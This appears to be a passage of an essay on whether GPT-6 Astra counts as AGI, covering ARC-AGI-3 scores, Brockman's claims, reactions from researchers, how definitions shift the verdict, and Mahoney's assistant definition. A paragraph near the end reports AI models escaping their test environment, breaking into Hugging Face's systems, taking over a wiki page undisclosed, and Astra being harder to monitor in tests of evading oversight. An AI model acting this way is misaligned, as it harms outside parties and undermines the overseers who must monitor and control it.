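A harness can also contain its designers' solution to the problem. Researchers at Duke built a harness after seeing a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game, but the score stayed at zero in another game. The researchers had supplied a strategy that worked for some games, which is the same problem as drilling. The Provider Adapter is different because it uses general settings from OpenAI's products and contains no advice about the games.

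Neither of Astra's scores measures the model alone, since even the standard harness controls what the model sees. Bennett argues more generally that software has no behaviour until it runs on hardware in an environment, so a claim about intelligence has to cover all three. The standard harness is useful for comparing different companies' models because it tests them under the same conditions. The higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, and because an employer would be buying the system with its memory switched on.

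ARC Prize now reports both scores, but still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That is a reasonable goal for a model, but a rather strict condition for general intelligence, since few people would do well if they lost every thought they hadn't written down.

### Why a full score is not proof

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the test, it said that a full score wouldn't prove a system was AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. The test's games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Clients are less consistent. An assistant may learn that a client likes short emails, then find that one offends the same client in a bad week.

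The word "any" in the definition is the main difficulty. The test samples one kind of learning, which is discovering how a small visual world works by acting in it. Learning to calm an angry supplier or to judge which of two reports is better written may depend on different abilities, and a result from 55 games is weak evidence about them.

Any test of learning also stays new for only a limited time. The public games have been available since March, and a developer could build thousands of similar ones to train a system on. The private games have different rules, so this practice should help less with them, but the score alone can't show how much of a system's performance comes from its training. The foundation responds by continuing to make new tests. It describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target, which makes sense for a research programme but is awkward for a definition,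 because passing a test never quite settles whether a system qualifies.

### What an employer would say

Defenders of performance definitions can reply that an employer pays for results. If the drilled assistant and the fresh one both get 90 requests out of 100 right, their work is worth the same, however they learned to do it. ARC Prize partly agrees, calling the automation of most economically valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. Chollet also concedes that performance on a task is the right measure when people want nothing from the system beyond that task as first specified.

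An assistant's job is seldom like that, and Chollet names personal assistants among the systems that need flexibility. Clients change their minds, suppliers close, and the accounts department introduces a new form. Suppose that 1 per cent of an office's original tasks give way to new ones each week. After 50 weeks, the share that remains is

$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.605$$

Suppose the two assistants scored equally on the test, and a year later both still get 90 per cent of the old tasks right. If the drilled one gets 20 per cent of the new tasks right and the fresh one gets 80 per cent, their overall scores are about 62 per cent for the drilled assistant and 86 per cent for the fresh one.

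The performance camp can reasonably answer that the original test was too short. An examiner who measured results over a year would have found the difference without any theory of learning. The developers might also retrain the drilled assistant every weekend, and the employer would then see no decline. But people would be doing part of the adapting, and the employer would depend on them. If the developers went out of business, the assistant would get steadily worse, much as Windows XP did after Microsoft stopped updating it.

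The ability to learn isn't enough for the job either. A brilliant graduate on the first morning may be able to learn anything in the office but not yet know enough to do the work. An accountant who took twenty years to become very good at the work can still do it well. Mahoney's definition requires the system to do the work, so an excellent learner would qualify only after it had learned. In reply to Wang, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) similarly suggested that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role in his definition, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent.

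For an assistant, much the same test can be used for definitions based on learning and those based on performance. The examiner gives the system ordinary office work, adds unfamiliar tasks every week, and doesn't let the developers change the system during the test. Performance on the familiar work shows whether the system can do the job now. The number of attempts it needs to handle each new task, compared with the number needed by a person who has the same manual, shows how well it learns.

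## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended that day's press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on social media that AGI had arrived. Neither specified what a system has to do to count as AGI.

### What Brockman claimed

Brockman's claims varied in strength. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. He also predicted that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." He was less sure which model would qualify in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*,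 which took place before the official announcement, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

At the briefing, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's account, quoted by Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, adds that Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

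News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had claimed that Astra is AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company thought Astra probably marked the onset of AGI, and gave the definition from OpenAI's charter, which made it sound as if OpenAI were claiming that machines now outperform people at most paid work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reported that Brockman thought Astra qualified. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported only that it "meaningfully approximates" AGI. But Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI, and Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, agreed. Brockman's own words support Horne and Bauschard, because he gave a personal opinion and didn't make a formal declaration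 when a reporter invited him to.

OpenAI's leaders didn't agree among themselves either. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) lists three different answers OpenAI executives gave about progress towards AGI: by the end of the year, 80 per cent, and Brockman's description of AGI as a spiritual concept.

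Brockman came closest to stating a criterion when Stratechery's interviewer asked whether an AGI would have to go on learning after its training. He answered that the system's ability to learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs was what mattered, and that whether it stored memories in the model itself or in notes it wrote was a detail. His examples of what people want included booking tickets and haircuts and getting good advice. An AI that met this criterion would be close to Mahoney's assistant, and the criterion is testable.

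He also offered some evidence that Astra is flexible. Over the year, OpenAI's staff had written detailed instructions to show its models how to do particular jobs, and a number of these now made Astra's work worse because it found better methods by itself. But Huxiu points out that the notation Astra invented while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games didn't carry over from one task to another. An assistant who kept forgetting useful methods could adapt quickly and still be exhausting to employ.

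### The AGI Society's review

On 10 September the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, published a review of the evidence. The review found that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted. It therefore compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed.

Many of these comparisons were incomplete. The review's table lists only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. According to the review, nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed components of general intelligence. Several of the older proposals, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, need a robot, so a model that works through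 a screen can't attempt them alone.

Astra's reported scores varied widely. It got 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the more generous harness. The scores closest to an assistant's work were lower:

| Test | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

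People who can do very difficult work can usually also do easier work. Few people who could answer the FrontierMath questions, for example, would fail at routine office software. Astra's scores suggest that this assumption is unsafe for machines, just as it was for chess programs.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials also didn't include a score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. A missing score isn't evidence of a bad one, but this score would have been the most relevant figure for judging whether Astra meets the charter's definition of AGI.

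The review also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together. Astra's part shows that it can turn a difficult proof into a form that a computer can check, which is impressive but a different skill from finding the proof.

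A month later, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that outside researchers and benchmark makers thought Astra's record scores depended heavily on optimised prompts. That criticism is weaker for ARC-AGI-3 than for scores that a company measures on its own model, because ARC Prize ran the test itself and the harness contained no advice about the games. The article also reports that OpenAI had abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

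### Responses from researchers

Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. He meant this as a reservation, but doing what a person does, and faster, is most of what Mahoney's 2007 definition requires. The definition requires only as much creativity as the assistant's work needs. It also requires accuracy, which Goertzel's remark doesn't address, and he was there to notice Astra's mistakes.

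Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra had matched every human mental ability. He promised to eat his hat if researchers didn't find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which it failed. They probably would find some, but Walsh's standard is much stricter than Mahoney's, because an employer can tolerate an assistant that fails at a children's puzzle irrelevant to the job.

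Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's definitions. She said that "economically valuable" depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and leaves out other kinds of value, such as care and ethical judgement. She also questioned OpenAI's other phrase, "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans, at what, and with which tools. She called the dispute "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem", and said she didn't believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. That is an equally good reason not to say that Astra isn't AGI.

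The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had drawn up ten tasks for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

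Many adults could do four of their tasks: following the plot of a new film, doing the same with a new novel, writing short biographies without inventing facts, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Three are professional work: writing a persuasive legal brief with no imaginary cases, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The remaining three are writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, and making a scientific discovery good enough for a Nobel Prize.

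A good human assistant might manage the four ordinary tasks and perhaps one of the professional ones, but hardly anyone could do eight. Passing would therefore give a machine a very strong claim to generality, but failing wouldn't show that it was less general than a person. Forrester accuses Marcus of raising his standard for AGI, since Marcus had already helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, which sets the standard at a well-educated adult, and several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence. The accusation is fair if Marcus treats eight out of ten as a requirement for AGI, but less fair to the original bet, which described that result only as strong evidence.

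### Who chooses the tasks

Small changes in a definition can change whether a system counts as AGI. Forlini recalled OpenAI's definition as a system that does "all" economically valuable work as well as humans or better. OpenAI's charter requires a system to do better than humans, but only at "most" such work. A machine that did every job exactly as well as people would meet Forlini's version but not the charter's, while one that beat people at 60 per cent of jobs and failed at the rest could meet only the charter's.

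Somebody who controls the choice of tasks can get a similar result without changing a word. Suppose that a system counts as general if it averages more than 50 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench. Weighted equally, Astra's scores average 57.8 per cent, so it passes. If AutomationBench counts for 70 per cent of the total and the other two for 15 per cent each, the average is

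$$0.7\times 41.4+0.15\times 72.6+0.15\times 59.3\approx 48.8\ \text{per cent,}$$

and the same system fails.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines how much such choices matter. It takes the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks, and checks it against five families of definitions and one position that rejects the question. The families differ in what they count as an achievement:

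| What the definition counts | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Position on a scale of capabilities | No |
| Profile of mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence of replacement |
| Nothing, because AGI is not a useful yes-or-no category | Refuses to answer |

According to the paper, the claim sounds convincing because it combines an easy standard with a demanding label. "Many tasks" is an easy standard because the person making the claim can choose the tasks. "A well-educated adult" suggests the full range of things such a person can do, and nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra can do them all. Announcing an "AGI era" alongside a list of record scores similarly suggests broader ability than the scores show.

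These verdicts are based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and a single author did the scoring. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 would now make the verdict on learning harder to defend, although ARC Prize still declines to call Astra AGI. The evidence about labour remains mixed. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI intensively were more likely than others to hire. It also reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than expected. Neither finding measures how much of the work machines were doing.

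The paper also recommends asking who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies the result, who checks it and who may change the rules. Brockman's company sells Astra, and Huang's company supplies much of the hardware that runs OpenAI's models. Marcus had a public bet on the outcome. These interests are a reason to prefer tests that somebody else chooses and marks. They don't make any of the three wrong, and the paper notes that a definition isn't false just because its author profits from it.

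Huxiu goes further, arguing that the dispute itself shows AGI hasn't arrived, because the controversy would have ended if AI had really crossed the threshold. *Definitional alignment* suggests otherwise. It borrows the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. Competent people go on disagreeing about these because the words express approval as well as describing things. If "intelligence" is partly such a word, people may still be arguing about AGI long after machines can do every job anyone has set as a test for it.

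### Mahoney's four tasks in late 2026

Mahoney wrote his definition long before anyone was selling such a machine, and he gave examples of the work. Some of the best available results come from different systems, so they show what an employer could get by using several models, not necessarily what any one model can do.

The evidence is strongest in mathematics, where AI now does work far beyond the ability of any human assistant. According to Axios, Astra helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. Fortune (2026) reports that the company judged this by its own metrics, and that by mid-August its researchers were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. This ratio measures how much work the agents did, and it would be the same if most of their output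 were discarded.

Epoch AI's tests are more useful here because its staff judged finished work, and neither Astra nor the newer November models met their standard for employees. These models may produce an extraordinary proof, and one that can operate a web browser can submit a paper, but an employer who asks for an experiment and a write-up still has to check whether the experiment worked.

**Consulting.** Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, where the work comes with a client and a finished brief. Mahoney's assistant would have to find both first. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI managed by itself. This experiment was closer to Mahoney's task in one respect, because the AI had to keep making decisions and deal with the results. The AI fell behind with the rent and approved staff leave too readily, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first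 four months. One shop proves little, since plenty of new shops with human managers also lose money and selling goods isn't consulting. The late rent is still relevant, because people hire assistants to remember things like that.

Mahoney asked only that the machine compose music and play it, so a program that did both badly would still qualify. The Remote Labor Index sets a better standard, because its judges compare each piece with one that a client paid for. But only about 6 per cent of its projects, or some 14 out of 240, involve music. A system could fail all of them and still score 94 per cent, so Fable 5.2's total of 41.3 per cent doesn't show how well it composes. An employer could find out by commissioning the same short piece from the machine and from a working composer, and asking listeners to choose between them without knowing which is which.

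**The cube.** Astra's ability to write programs should help a great deal with this task. The five visible sides identify the four hidden edge pieces but not always their positions. Four pieces can fill four places in 24 orders, and each can face either way, so there are at most

$$4!\times 2^4=384$$

arrangements to consider. A short program can try them all, discard those that contradict the visible stickers or break the rules of the cube, and display whatever remains. In one trial of ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote a program to solve a maze, which is a similar kind of job.

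Reading the cube may be harder than reasoning about it. The camera captures 45 stickers, and a system that identifies each colour correctly 99 per cent of the time gets all 45 right in about 64 per cent of attempts, if its mistakes are independent. Orange and red are easy to confuse under a desk lamp. Some misreadings would produce an impossible cube, such as one with ten red stickers, and a program that checks for this could request another image. The employer can test this in an afternoon with a camera and a few well-scrambled cubes.

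### Speed, accuracy and work without supervision

OpenAI advertised Astra as doing the most complex professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy and insight. "Speed" and "accuracy" are also Mahoney's words, but "unmatched" could mean unmatched by people or by other models.

Most published speed comparisons are with other models. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra took about 40 minutes on OSWorld tasks, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is nearly twice as fast, but it doesn't show how Astra compares with a human assistant. Brockman did compare Astra with people, telling reporters that it fills in forms and works through spreadsheets "often at superhuman speed". In a video that Axios describes, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. A company chooses what goes into such a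 video, but this one does illustrate that Astra can work on several jobs at once, which few assistants can do.

Doing the work quickly costs more with Astra than with Kimi K3. TechRepublic lists Astra's prices as $10 per million tokens it reads and $50 per million it writes. Doing the monthly expenses in the earlier example, with 400,000 tokens to read and 60,000 to write, would therefore cost $7 before any discount. Half an hour of a person's time would cost $10 at $20 an hour, or $2.50 at $5 an hour. Brockman argues that buyers should look at the price of a finished task, since an expensive model that succeeds at once can be cheaper than one that needs dozens of attempts. He is right, but Astra can have this advantage only on tasks it completes correctly.

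The case for Astra is weakest on accuracy. It scores 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 and earns less than half of the available marks on AutomationBench. People would lose marks too, and these scores don't compare Astra with them. To apply Mahoney's definition, an examiner would have to give the same tasks to working assistants under the same conditions. Until then, the best evidence comes from judges who apply an employer's standards, and at Epoch the models fell short.

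An assistant also has to work reliably without supervision. Huxiu writes that the length of work GPT-6 can do alone falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent. METR gives the same 12-hour figure for the older Claude Opus 4.6, so Huxiu's numbers may describe that model instead. Even if Astra does considerably better, an employer would want a success rate well above 80 per cent from an assistant who pays suppliers.

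Employers dismiss assistants for serious misconduct, however good their other work is. In July OpenAI disclosed that models in testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune reports that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page of a German wiki, and that OpenAI hadn't disclosed it. An OpenAI vice president told reporters that the company had taken particular care to train Astra to stay within what the user intended. But OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, which makes it harder to find out whether that training worked.

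On this evidence, the best systems of late 2026 probably don't yet meet Mahoney's 2007 definition. They are fast enough for much of the work and far better than any human assistant at some of it, but they make too many mistakes that somebody else has to find. An employer who reads everything before it goes out might get more from Astra than from a human assistant, but the definition doesn't mention that kind of checking.

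### Mahoney's view in December 2025

By the time Astra was released, Mahoney had stopped describing AGI as something that arrives. In an essay published about eight months earlier, on 25 December 2025, he wrote that people had had AI for three years and that it had "yet to put a dent in the job market". He thought this was because machines lacked knowledge about individual people. In 2013 he had estimated that automating human labour would cost $1 quadrillion, mostly to collect a billion bits of knowledge from each person, which can be done only as fast as people can speak or type.

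His older figures reproduce that total. At 10 bits a second, a billion bits take about 28,000 hours to say. At $5 an hour, and with about 7.2 billion people alive in 2013, the cost is

$$28{,}000\times 5\times 7.2\times10^9\approx 10^{15}\ \text{dollars.}$$

An office wouldn't need to give a model everything an assistant knows, since most of it is common knowledge that the model has already read. But the rest includes which supplier will wait for payment and which client mustn't hear about a delay. A model can't run somebody's diary without such knowledge, though it can solve a famous mathematics problem without it because the problem is in print.

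The essay also rejects the idea that intelligence is "a threshold to be crossed only once". Mahoney was criticising the theory that the first machine to surpass people would immediately improve itself beyond their control. He replied that computers had long been smarter than people on some tests but not others, and that even very simple programs can improve themselves. His argument also applies to Brockman's prediction that people will one day agree on when AGI was created. An assistant's job requires many abilities, and machines have long been able to do the arithmetic, so there may be no single date to agree on.
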